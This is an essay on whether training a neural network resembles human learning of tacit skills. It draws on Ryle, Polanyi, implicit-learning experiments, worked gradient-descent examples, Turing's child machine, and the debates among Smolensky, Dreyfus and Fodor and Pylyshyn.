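# Is training a neural network like human learning?

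## Skills people have but cannot put into words

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training automatically adjusts those weights so that the network's outputs score better on examples or tasks. No programmer writes the procedure that the trained network follows. People also do many things well that nobody explained to them and that they could not explain to anyone else, such as keeping their balance, recognising a friend across the street, or noticing that a sentence in their own language sounds wrong. This raises the question of whether training a network is like human learning, and in particular like the way people pick up skills they cannot explain.

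Someone who compares a neural network to a practised performer will not expect it to explain well how it works, and may start to wonder whether there is anyone there who has learned something. That question will seem confused to people who see the network as an elaborate tool. Courts have used the comparison too, but its human side is less settled than it looks. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what a skill is, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether people learn things without being aware of them.

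### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the debate its vocabulary. His *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, such as cook an omelette or make a good joke. Ryle opposed the "intellectualist" view that doing something intelligently consists of two steps, considering some truth or rule and then acting on it, and that the intelligence lies in the considering.

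Ryle argues against this by imagining a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all on demand but may still play stupidly, because the right maxim does not occur to him when he needs it or because he cannot see how it applies to the position on the board.

Ryle's regress argument is meant to block a reply the intellectualist might give, that the bad player lacks some further truth about when to use which maxim. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule and then applies it. People can choose and apply a rule well or badly, so to do it well they would first have to consider a second rule, about how to use the first. They can use the second rule well or badly too, so they would need a third, and so on forever. No intelligent act could begin. Since people do act intelligently,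 they must at some point apply a rule without consulting another one. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with instructions that call for a screwdriver. The reader must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use it, and if that skill also needed instructions, the instructions would never end.

Ryle's regress argument rules out the view that all skill consists in consulting rules, but some skill may, and a beginner with a cookery book consults them constantly. The argument also does not obviously refute the idea that people store rules and apply them without ever considering them, because then no act of considering starts the regress. Ryle called this move a "shuffle" and replied that a fool might have any amount of stored knowledge and still not know how to use it. He seems right that stored truths do not explain a skill without an account of how people come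 to apply them. Philosophers still dispute whether such an account would vindicate the intellectualist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* cautions that assuming hidden states of grasping propositions from the start begs the question against Ryle.

Ryle argued that people usually learn a skill before anyone writes down its rules. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle set out the forms of valid argument, and they cooked before Mrs Beeton published recipes. Ryle thought the written rules were useful for teaching beginners.

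Ryle also thought there were two ways to teach someone to do something without reciting rules. Drill produces blind habits, as in a circus seal or a recruit learning to march. The other way, which Ryle called "training", produces a skill. A recruit who learns to shoot or read a map this way comes to recognise and correct his mistakes, and goes on to teach himself. Ryle was not writing about neural networks, and the later use of "training" for them does not settle which of his two processes they resemble.

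### Polanyi's bicycle

Ryle's cook and chess player show their knowledge in what they do. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that guides what someone does but that they cannot fully put into words. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces the slogan "we can know more than we can tell" to his book *The Tacit Dimension*. The standard example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962) observes in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she stays upright.

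An explanation does exist. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives it in one line. When the bicycle tips to one side by an angle α, the rider must steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

r ∝ v²/α

Steering into the lean makes the bicycle travel round part of a circle, and the force that was about to topple it now holds it on that circle. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, equates the turning effects to get the circle's radius, R = v²/(g sin A), where v is the speed, A is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles the sine nearly equals the angle, which gives Polanyi's proportion. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the curve should have a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius drops to about 7 metres, so a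 slow rider has to turn much more sharply to recover from the same lean.

Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi calls such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". The formula specifies only a curve, but a learner needs to feel the lean early enough and move her arms and trunk by the right amount.

The example also shows the difference between following a rule, which means being guided by it, and merely conforming to it, which means behaving as the rule describes. The cyclist conforms to Polanyi's formula, but that alone proves very little, because a stone conforms to the law of falling bodies and no one thinks the stone knows anything. People are inclined to say that the cyclist knows something because she once could not ride, improved with practice, and notices when she is getting it wrong.

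Polanyi considered two objections. The first is that motion studies can identify the muscular acts that make up a skill, so the knowledge can be put into words. The answer is that the performer could coordinate those acts before anyone had studied them, and that practising them separately does not teach the knack of combining them. The second objection is that teachers do pass skills on. Polanyi agreed, but said that the pupil has to bridge a gap between the instruction and the performance by her own effort, and in doing so discovers what the teacher could not tell her.

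Someone else may be able to describe a skill that its owner cannot. According to Chicago Reference's summary of his book, Harry Collins distinguishes things people could describe if someone took the trouble from things the body can do but the person cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. He also includes a collective kind of tacit knowledge.

A person may or may not be aware of using tacit knowledge. Polanyi distinguishes focal awareness, of what a person attends to, from subsidiary awareness, of what she relies on while attending to something else. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling her whole body, though she could not state the principles by which she keeps her balance. But in a laboratory study that Polanyi cites, people learned to switch off an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

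### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

Skiers and cyclists illustrate such skills well, but they are poor subjects for experiments because nobody controls what they have seen and practised. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published a study of learning in which the experimenter controlled both, and coined the term "implicit learning". The term now usually means picking up regularities without intending to and without being able to state them.

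Reber used an artificial grammar, a small diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a "grammatical" string. *Implicit learning* (Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer, 1998) gives an example in which TSSXS is grammatical and TSSXK is not. In experiments of this type, participants first memorise a set of grammatical strings, with no hint that they follow rules. The experimenter then tells them that there were rules, without saying what they are, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules.

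Reber's participants sorted 79% of 44 new letter strings correctly, where guessing would give about 50%, but they could not report the rules. Reber concluded that people have an unconscious mechanism that extracts abstract rules from examples. If he was right, his participants had acquired something very like what philosophers call tacit knowledge in a single session under controlled conditions.

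Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, accepted that participants could sort the strings but rejected the conclusion that they did so using unconscious knowledge. They proposed two conditions for a test of awareness. The Information Criterion requires the test to cover the information that people actually used. If participants sorted the strings by familiar letter pairs, asking them for the rules of the grammar will not reveal what they know, even if they are fully conscious of the pairs. The Sensitivity Criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. The question "What were the rules?" gives participants little to prompt their memory, whereas the sorting task shows them a string. A person might therefore sort well and report badly while drawing on the same conscious knowledge in both tasks.

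Experiments by other psychologists supported the first of these complaints. Perruchet and Pacteau tested how well people recognised letter pairs after the usual memorising, and participants rated only 3 of the 25 pairs they had seen as less familiar than any new pair. The same participants were good at rejecting strings that contained an illegal pair but much worse at rejecting strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order (scores of 22 and 7, on a scale where zero means random answers). Someone who had learned the grammar would have rejected both kinds of string. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson built a computer model that stored only chunks of strings, and its judgments had a correlation of 0.935 with those of trained participants.

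Reber's participants had probably learned which letters tend to go together rather than the grammar itself. That was enough to score well above chance, though well below perfect. It is less clear whether they were aware of the knowledge they used. When Reber and Allen asked people to justify each decision as they made it, the participants gave reasons for 821 of 2,000 strings, often citing the first two letters. Shanks and St. John attributed the other decisions to guessing or to knowledge that verbal report could not elicit. In another study, trained participants gave instructions to partners who had seen no strings. According to Cleeremans and colleagues, people who rely on such reports do better than chance but never as well as those who were trained. Some knowledge therefore goes unreported, possibly because people have too little confidence in it to mention it.

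Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning in this task or any other they reviewed. Four years later, Cleeremans and colleagues reported that the consensus answer to "can we learn without awareness?" was most likely no, though they thought it undeniable that some mental processing is unconscious.

Much of the later argument has been about statistics. Researchers often pick out the participants who score at or below chance on an awareness test and check whether those people learned anyway. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, objects that regression to the mean can make this method misleading, because some people score low on a noisy test by bad luck and are more aware than they appear. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* demonstrates the problem with 1,000 simulated participants, each with a single store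 of knowledge that fed both a speed measure and an awareness measure, with separate random noise in each. Overall, the simulated participants were 100 milliseconds faster on displays they had seen before. Those with awareness scores of zero or less were still about 70 milliseconds faster, which looks like unconscious learning even though the model contained no separate unconscious knowledge. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, have since proposed a solution.

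Better statistics may not be enough, because the tests can also err in the other direction. A participant who picks the right answer in a recognition test may be relying on a gut feeling, which could come from unconscious knowledge. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* concludes that if either kind of knowledge can produce a good score, the score is weak evidence of which kind it was. Some researchers use confidence instead. They count knowledge as unconscious when people who believe they are guessing still do better than chance, or when confidence is unrelated to accuracy (*Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*). But *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction* points out that every such measure assumes a theory of consciousness, and there is no agreed theory.

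Psychologists still disagree about whether people can learn complex rules unconsciously. A paper from late 2024, *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, describes artificial grammar learning as happening without conscious awareness. A 2023 study of adults exposed to a new language, *Can adults learn L2 grammar after prolonged exposure under incidental conditions?*, found that those who became aware of the patterns learned more of the grammar, even though nobody had set out to learn it. Neither side denies that people regularly perform better than they could by using only the rules they describe unprompted. A comparison between networks and human skill can safely rely on that finding, but not on the claim that people learn complex rules unconsciously, which psychologists have not shown.

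### Acquisition, state and exercise

Cleeremans and colleagues note that researchers use "implicit" to describe the process of acquiring knowledge, the knowledge that results, or its retrieval. This ambiguity is part of the difficulty, and it also affects comparisons with networks, so it helps to distinguish acquisition, state and exercise. A cyclist's acquisition of her skill is the weeks she spends wobbling. The state is whatever she retains, even when asleep, that makes her able to ride. The exercise is the riding. In a network, the counterparts are training, the weights it produces, and running the network on a new input.

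A network may resemble a human learner in how it acquires a skill, the state it ends up in, or how it performs, without resembling one in the other two. Polanyi describes a learner driver who memorizes the manual and follows its instructions at the wheel until the text fades to the back of his mind. His driving has become tacit even though he learned it from explicit instructions. Someone who picked up a skill without instruction may later study her own movements and write the manual. A drilled performer and a properly taught one can perform the same way, although only the taught one is in a state that lets him notice and correct mistakes. So a network could produce humanlike answers after training that is very unlike human learning, or learn by something like practice and end up in a state with no human parallel.

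The same distinction applies to Reber's experiment. The 79% measures exercise. Whether the participants had rules or letter pairs is a question about their state, and it can largely be settled from the pattern of their errors. Whether they were aware of what they were learning at the time is a question about acquisition. There is the least evidence on this question, because asking people while they are learning draws their attention to what they are supposed not to notice.

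## How training a network differs from writing a program

The clearest difference between a neural network and an ordinary program is how each acquires its abilities. In explicit programming, a person writes out the steps the computer will carry out. In training, people instead supply examples or a way of scoring results. Sorting photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is a useful example because, although almost everyone can do it, very few can explain how they do it.

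### Writing rules for cats

A programmer who wanted a cat detector might begin by describing a cat. In a talk transcribed by digitalcast.jp, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li recalls that early researchers gave the computer a mathematical description of a cat's shape, including its round face, pointed ears and long tail. Li then showed the audience a curled-up cat that didn't fit the description.

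The programmer can add a second description for curled-up cats, but she will soon need others for cats seen from behind or half hidden by a curtain. Many dogs also have pointy ears and long tails, so each time she loosens the rules to include more cats, she risks including some dogs. A more basic problem is that the computer receives only numbers for the colour and brightness of each dot in the picture, so she must write rules for finding an ear among those numbers before she can use a rule about ears.

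The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, describes how hard it is to write rules that identify chairs. A rule that requires legs, arms, a seat and a back will miss many chairs, and a rule that makes the back optional will include tables. Any schoolchild can identify chairs more accurately than these rules do. Autor calls this problem Polanyi's paradox, after Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Conventional programming means telling a computer how to do a task, so programmers cannot use it to automate a skill that nobody can put into words.

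Polanyi's paradox helps explain why computers took over multiplication and payroll long before they could identify a bird from a glimpse. People developed arithmetic as a set of explicit rules, and a payroll program carries out much the same steps clerks once did by hand. Sight and movement evolved without anyone having to write down how they work.

Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by simplifying the surroundings until explicit rules are enough. Autor gives the example of car factories, where robots fitted windscreens on the assembly line, while firms that replaced broken windscreens employed human technicians because each job was different. He also pointed out that Google's self-driving car then relied on maps that people had painstakingly prepared, and signalled for its human operator to take over when the road did not match the map.

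Nobody can standardize the world's cats in this way. In 2007, telling cats from dogs in photographs still looked hard enough for computers that Elson, Douceur and colleagues, in *Asirra*, proposed using the task to keep automated programs out of websites. Visitors had to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. People passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds, and the designers expected computers to fail almost always unless machine vision made a major advance.

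### Training a single weight

A programmer can train a network to recognize cats without having to describe one. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is.

The smallest possible network has one weight and multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose that the input is 2, the target (the output the trainer wants) is 3, and the weight starts at 0.5. One round of training goes like this:

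1. Run the network. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low.
2. Calculate the loss. A common choice is half the square of the error, which here gives ½(1 − 3)² = 2.
3. Calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. For this network it equals (output − target) × input, or (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss.
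4. Multiply the gradient by a small number, the step size, and subtract the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9.

The −4 means that raising the weight by a thousandth, from 0.5 to 0.501, lowers the loss by about four thousandths, from 2 to 1.996.

With the new weight of 0.9, the output is 1.8 and the loss is 0.72. The computer then repeats the round:

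| Rounds completed | Weight | Output | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.72 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 0.259 | −1.44 |
| 3 | 1.284 | 2.568 | 0.093 | −0.864 |
| 10 | 1.494 | 2.988 | 0.00007 | −0.024 |

Each round moves the weight 40% of the remaining distance to 1.5, so the corrections shrink along with the error. Psychologists have also used this pattern to model conditioning in animals.

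Nobody wrote the weight of 1.5 into the program, but someone did supply the input of 2 and the target of 3, and dividing 3 by 2 gives the same weight. With a single weight, training is just a slow way to do division. It becomes useful when there are so many weights and examples that nobody could work out the right values directly.

### From one weight to millions

A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs takes in the numbers for every pixel and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1, which the designers treat as the probability that the picture shows a cat. The target for this number is 1 for pictures that people have labelled as cats and 0 for those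 labelled as dogs.

The gradient is more complicated when a network has more than one layer. If a network multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂, the gradient for w₁ is (output − target) × w₂ × input. The right correction for one weight therefore depends on the current value of the other. Back-propagation efficiently calculates the gradients for all the weights together, working backwards from the output. Otherwise, the computer goes through the same four steps as before, with millions of weights and thousands of pictures.

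Computers got better at telling cats from dogs in stages. In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, Golle trained a classifier on the colour and texture of pictures from the security test. It classified 82.7% of the pictures correctly, which was enough to get all 12 right in 10.3% of tests. An earlier estimate for such attacks was 0.2%. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014) reports that a neural network entered by Pierre Sermanet then won a public contest with 98.9% correct. If its mistakes were independent of one another, it would get all 12 pictures right about 88% of the time. That is still worse than people did on the security test, but far better than the test's designers had expected of a program.

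Engineers can reuse a network that has already been trained. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* describes running 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs through a network already trained on other images, and using the numbers it produced as descriptions of the pictures. Training a simple classifier on three quarters of those descriptions took 36 seconds, and the classifier sorted 98.9% of the remaining pictures correctly.

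Training a network on people's labels does not guarantee that it learns the rules people use, although Autor described machine learning as a way of inferring the rules that people "tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". A low loss means that the network's outputs match the labels, which it might achieve with quite different rules. Autor also gave a reason to expect this. People may recognise a chair partly by working out whether someone could sit on it comfortably, which is how they know that a traffic cone is not a chair. A network trained only on labelled pictures has to rely on what chairs look like, at least at first.

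Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.1, the loss for that word is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.6. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that comes next in it.

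For some tasks, nobody can supply a target for each action, but someone can tell whether the whole attempt succeeded, and training can then use reward. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, illustrates this with a machine that Donald Michie built from 304 matchboxes in the early 1960s, which learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position on the board and held beads whose colours stood for moves. An operator found the box for the current position, took out a bead without looking and made the move it indicated. If the machine lost, the operator threw away the beads he had drawn during the game. After a draw he put each bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win he put it back with three more.

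The box for the opening move started with 12 beads, four each for a corner, an edge and the centre, so the machine began in a corner a third of the time. If it opened in a corner and won, the box would then hold seven corner beads out of 15, and the chance of a corner opening would rise to 47%. After a loss, the chance would fall to three in 11, or 27%. The operator rewarded or punished every move in a game alike, so a good move in a lost game also lost a bead, and the better moves became more likely only over many games.

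Developers also train neural networks by reward, on the same principle as the matchboxes, although the matchboxes were not a neural network and did not use gradient descent. The network produces an answer or an action, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a computer instead of programming it is almost as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a machine could pass for a person in written conversation with a program of no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish the program in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He thought a faster method seemed desirable.

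Turing suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because a simple mechanism would be easy to program. He did not expect to get the child machine right the first time, so the experimenter would try to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another.

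Part of the machine's education would use rewards and punishments, which Turing defined without assuming that the machine had feelings. A signal is a punishment if it makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward if it makes them more likely to. Michie's matchboxes fit this definition. Turing had already taught a learning machine of this kind a few things, though he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

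Turing also saw that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil receives no more information than the number of them allows. He imagined that a child would be very sore after discovering the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Next-word prediction avoids this problem because the network's loss depends on the actual next word at every point in the poem. Turing proposed using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, and then teaching it mostly by giving orders.

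Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still being able to predict its behaviour to some extent. By contrast, someone programming a computer to do a calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing used this contrast to answer Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. Programmers turn to training because people cannot explain their own skills. Sixty-four years after Turing wrote, Autor called it "a lovely irony" that programmers cannot find out from a trained program why it makes the decisions it does.

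### Training is itself a program

A sceptic can reply that all of this is still programming. Someone wrote the four steps of gradient descent, and the computer carries them out exactly. It will produce the same network every time if the starting weights, the examples, their order and the arithmetic are the same. Even the finished network is only a long list of multiplications and additions that a person could in principle write out by hand.

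Turing considered a version of this objection. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react whatever happens to it, those rules never change, so it seems paradoxical to say that the machine learns. He accepted that the basic rules stay the same, but replied that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for the time being. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because legislators can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the constitution stays the same. In the one-weight network, the weight changes while the instruction to subtract a tenth of the gradient stays the same.

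The sceptic is right about the training procedure, but describing the procedure doesn't describe the skill it produces. Michie's operator followed a few rules for opening boxes and moving beads. The rules didn't mention blocking an opponent's line, and someone who had never seen the game could follow them perfectly. The machine's play improved because the numbers of beads changed, and nobody had decided what those numbers should be. Similarly, a programmer can write under 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and the finished network may have millions of weights. If she trains it on pictures of birds instead of cats and dogs, much the same code will produce a network with a different skill.

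Written out, the finished network's arithmetic would be a complete procedure, but no person composed it, and nobody could learn from reading it what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The skill therefore did not come from a programmer's description, though a sceptic can still doubt that the computer has learned anything in the sense in which a child learns.

### What people still decide

Even if nobody writes the skill down, people decide much about how a network acquires it. Brooks complains that many people think they can pour machine learning on any hard problem, like water or fertiliser. In his account, every successful application depends on engineers who analyse the problem, choose and connect the algorithms, and may spend months collecting the right data.

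His matchbox example supports this. A simple version of the machine would need 2,201 boxes. Michie noticed that many positions are rotations or reflections of each other and gave each such group a single box, which reduced the number to 304. What the machine learned about one corner of the board then applied to all four, because Michie had built in the board's symmetry, which the machine would otherwise have needed many more games to learn. The choice of opponent may have mattered too. Michie reported that the machine became quite good after 220 games, but it did not do nearly so well when Brooks simulated it, and he suspects that Michie trained it on carefully chosen games.

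The designer of a neural network makes similar choices. In networks for images, engineers often apply the same weights at every position, so that the network can recognize a pattern it learned in one corner anywhere in the picture. Someone also decides which pictures to include, who will label them and how to measure the loss. The step size matters too. In the one-weight example, a step size of 0.5 would make the weight alternate between 0.5 and 2.5 forever, and the loss would never fall.

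Training requires such choices. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that a mind with no structure would learn no more from experience than a slab of rock would. He thinks the useful question is what kind of structure a learner starts with. Structure can be specific to one task, like a mechanism that detects only flies, or general, like a memory that can store any experience. By this standard, the rule that cats have pointy ears is highly specific, and using the same weights across a whole picture is fairly general. People who train networks have mostly moved from building in specific rules to building in general structure.

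Researchers moved gradually from writing programs to training them, and many systems combine the two. Brooks describes the draughts program that Arthur Samuel developed at IBM in the 1950s, which calculated more than thirty measures of how good a position was and adjusted how much weight to give each one. By 1961 it had beaten the Connecticut state champion. Golle chose colour and texture as the features for his cat detector, and training determined how to use them. In Sermanet's network, training shaped the intermediate measurements as well.

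Some explicit instruction has returned with today's language models. Developers write down principles for how a model should behave, and may train it by having a model judge answers against those principles and rewarding the better ones. Users then tell the finished model what they want in ordinary words, which changes its output but not its weights. This is close to Turing's proposal to teach a machine to obey orders first and then give it orders.

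The written principles are still very different from a conventional program. A principle such as "be honest" does not specify which words to produce in reply to a given question, and a model needs a lot of training before such a sentence usefully affects its answers. Ryle's bad chess player had the same difficulty with maxims, which he could recite but not apply.

Programming and training therefore differ in degree, depending on how much of the skill someone could learn by reading what people wrote. A person who studied a payroll program could then do the payroll by hand. Reading everything that the makers of a language model wrote, including the code and the principles, would teach that person how to train a model and how its makers wanted it to behave, but very little about how to put together a sentence.

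## The view that training forms something like unconscious skill

Few fluent speakers could explain how to put a sentence together. They picked up the skill from years of listening and talking, and a language model acquires its abilities through a huge number of small corrections. Some people conclude that the two processes produce the same sort of skill, one that works without consulting any rules. This view is older than language models, and its fullest statement dates from 1988, when networks were small and researchers were still arguing about whether networks could model the mind at all.

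### Smolensky's two processors

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, sets out a version of connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Smolensky starts with the knowledge that people write down for each other. Laws and physics textbooks spell out rules and steps so that readers with little experience of the subject can use them and different readers reach the same result. Someone who follows these steps one at a time is using what Smolensky calls the conscious rule interpreter. An ordinary computer models this kind of thinking well because it also carries out explicit instructions in order.

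The intuitive processor handles nearly everything else, including perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the hunches of chess players and physicists. The two processors are ways of working, not parts of the brain. People who learn a skill from instructions gradually move from rules to intuition.

Most cognitive scientists had assumed that intuition also works by applying rules, but unconsciously. On this hypothesis, a student who consciously applies the laws in a physics textbook becomes an expert who applies a streamlined version of them without noticing. The expert's rules would have the same form as the student's and be about the same things, such as forces and masses. Smolensky calls this the "unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis" and rejects it.

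The reasons Smolensky lists are mostly disappointments with the hypothesis. Programs built on it seemed too brittle to model human expertise. Putting expert knowledge into rules seemed impractical for many subjects, including common sense, and researchers had learned almost nothing from the hypothesis about how the brain represents knowledge. Smolensky said that a hunch motivated the search for an alternative, and that a substantial test of that hunch was probably at least a decade away.

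His alternative is that the intuitive processor is a system of numerical units. Each unit has an activation, a number that changes in response to the activations of other units. In a 2012 essay, *Cognition*, Smolensky gives a typical equation for the activation aₖ of unit k:

daₖ/dt = −aₖ + f(Σⱼ Wₖⱼaⱼ)

Wₖⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit k, and f is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If unit k receives input from two units with activations of 1 and 0.5, through weights of 2 and −1, the weighted total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which f maps to about 0.82. The activation of unit k then moves towards 0.82 while its inputs stay the same. The system's knowledge is in the weights, which change during learning according to a second equation.

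In such a system, an everyday concept like coffee is a pattern of activation across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky infers that the exact laws of intuition are about activations and weights, and that any description in terms of concepts like coffee or force will be incomplete, informal or approximate. He compares such descriptions to Newton's mechanics, which works very well for everyday objects although quantum mechanics is more exact.

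Dietrich and Fields, in a commentary that accompanied the article, objected that an exact description in everyday concepts must exist, because anyone who knew the equations, and which patterns stood for which concepts, could calculate how the concepts would behave as precisely as they liked. Smolensky replied that such descriptions might exist in principle but would be too unwieldy for building models or making predictions. The hypothesis is therefore only that intuition is too complicated for an exact description in everyday terms to be useful, not that it is indescribable.

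A small network for reasoning about an electrical circuit shows what Smolensky had in mind. It answers questions such as how the voltages change when a resistance increases. He and a colleague built in its expertise by hand rather than training it. Many of its units each stand for one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow, such as a higher resistance with the same current and a higher voltage. If the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it always gives the answer that Ohm's law requires, as if the law were written into it. But if the information it receives is contradictory, it settles on an answer that satisfies as many of the circuit's laws as possible, which a system that treated Ohm's law as an unbreakable rule would not do.

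Smolensky also sketched how a skill might pass from rules to intuition. Suppose a network can already handle language and has stored a rule of the form "if this happens, do that" as a pattern of activation. When the situation arises, the part of the pattern that describes it brings back the part that describes the action. The network then carries out the action, which also gives it an example to learn from. After enough examples, the weights produce the response before the network can retrieve the rule.

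Smolensky suggested that people are conscious only of large patterns that stay stable for a relatively long time. A rule has to stay stable while someone interprets it, but a practised response does not need a stable pattern. That would explain why Polanyi's learner driver gradually stops thinking about the manual. Smolensky admitted that nobody could yet build a network that interpreted verbal rules, so he was describing a possible mechanism without a working example.

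### From the beginner's rules to the expert's response

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, reached a similar view by thinking about human experts. They proposed a five-stage model of skill in 1986 and later illustrated it with chess in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992). A beginner follows strict rules about features anyone can pick out on any board, such as how many pieces each side has. With more experience she notices things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. Later she sees at a glance what the position is about, such as the need to defend her king, and the relevant details stand out. For a master, "the right move just pops into his head".

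Dreyfus and Dreyfus did not think that a master runs through the beginner's rules very quickly. They pointed out that an expert who goes back to the rules becomes halting and clumsy. In their account, experts do deliberate when they have time, but mostly about whether their past experience fits the present case and whether they have overlooked something.

On this account, conventional programs failed to match experts because a programmer had to supply a theory of the subject, and experts don't use one. Someone who trains a network instead supplies examples of past situations and the correct responses to them. The Dreyfus brothers doubted that networks would generalise from these examples as people do, but thought networks had at least removed the need for a theory.

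Dreyfus and Dreyfus also considered an idea they attributed to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, that experts remember tens of thousands of past cases and look up the ones most like the present one. This would explain expertise without rules or a finely tuned network. They objected that nobody had said how to measure likeness or what to do when similar cases suggest different responses. They also thought looking up cases would be too slow to explain how effortlessly experts respond.

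They held that formal instruction shapes how later experience changes the brain, although nobody could find the beginner's rules in the expert's brain afterwards. This makes chess an awkward comparison for a network, which starts with random weights and is never taught a beginner's rules. A child's first language is a better comparison, because children speak fluently before anyone teaches them grammar.

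### Whether there are really no rules

Smolensky was using networks to explain people. Someone who wants to draw a conclusion about networks has to argue in the other direction, roughly like this:

1. Practice changes a person's brain until she responds well to new situations without applying rules, even unconsciously.
2. Training changes a network's weights until it responds well to new inputs without applying rules.
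3. If two abilities both come from gradual adjustment through experience, and both work without rules, they are the same sort of ability.
4. So training gives a network something like a person's unconscious skill.

The philosopher John Searle would object to the word "unconscious" here, because he held that a state is mental only if it could become conscious. Even without that word, the argument depends on neither the person nor the network using rules, and the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

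Experts' inability to state rules is poor evidence that they have none. To work out whether Reber's participants had learned rules, psychologists had to study the participants' errors rather than their reports.

Speed doesn't settle whether an expert is following rules, either. The philosopher R. J. Nelson, in another commentary on Smolensky, pointed out that a computer chip adds numbers by following an algorithm that engineers built into its circuits. The chip never looks up a written rule for addition, and its parts work in parallel, but the algorithm still governs what it does. An expert's brain might likewise have built-in rules that operate too fast for her to notice.

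The failure of programs based on experts' rules is stronger evidence. It shows that the rules engineers extracted were not enough to reproduce expert performance, but the experts might have been using other rules that nobody extracted. Dreyfus and Dreyfus said that the rule-based picture was "exceedingly implausible" but not provably mistaken. They also cited the success of neural networks, which could behave fairly intelligently although nobody could interpret their calculations as applying a theory. This shows that a system can behave that way without applying such a theory, but it doesn't show that people do.

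The claim about networks has a similar gap. Programmers don't give a network rules for telling cats from dogs, but training might produce something inside it that functions as a rule. To find out, researchers need to define what would count as a rule in a system that has no written ones.

### Parts of thoughts and new instructions

Some critics thought networks had too little structure to model thinking at all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are. The thought that John loves Mary contains a part that stands for Mary, and the same part appears in a different role in the thought that Mary loves John. Thinking depends on this structure because what follows from a thought depends on how its parts fit together.

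A network that only switches on units for John, Mary and loving cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Its designer could give it separate units for "Mary as subject" and "Mary as object", but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these labels make sense only to the designer. Inside the network, the two units have no more in common than any other two. They accepted that a network could be wired to process genuine symbols, but argued that it would then be only the hardware on which the rules run.

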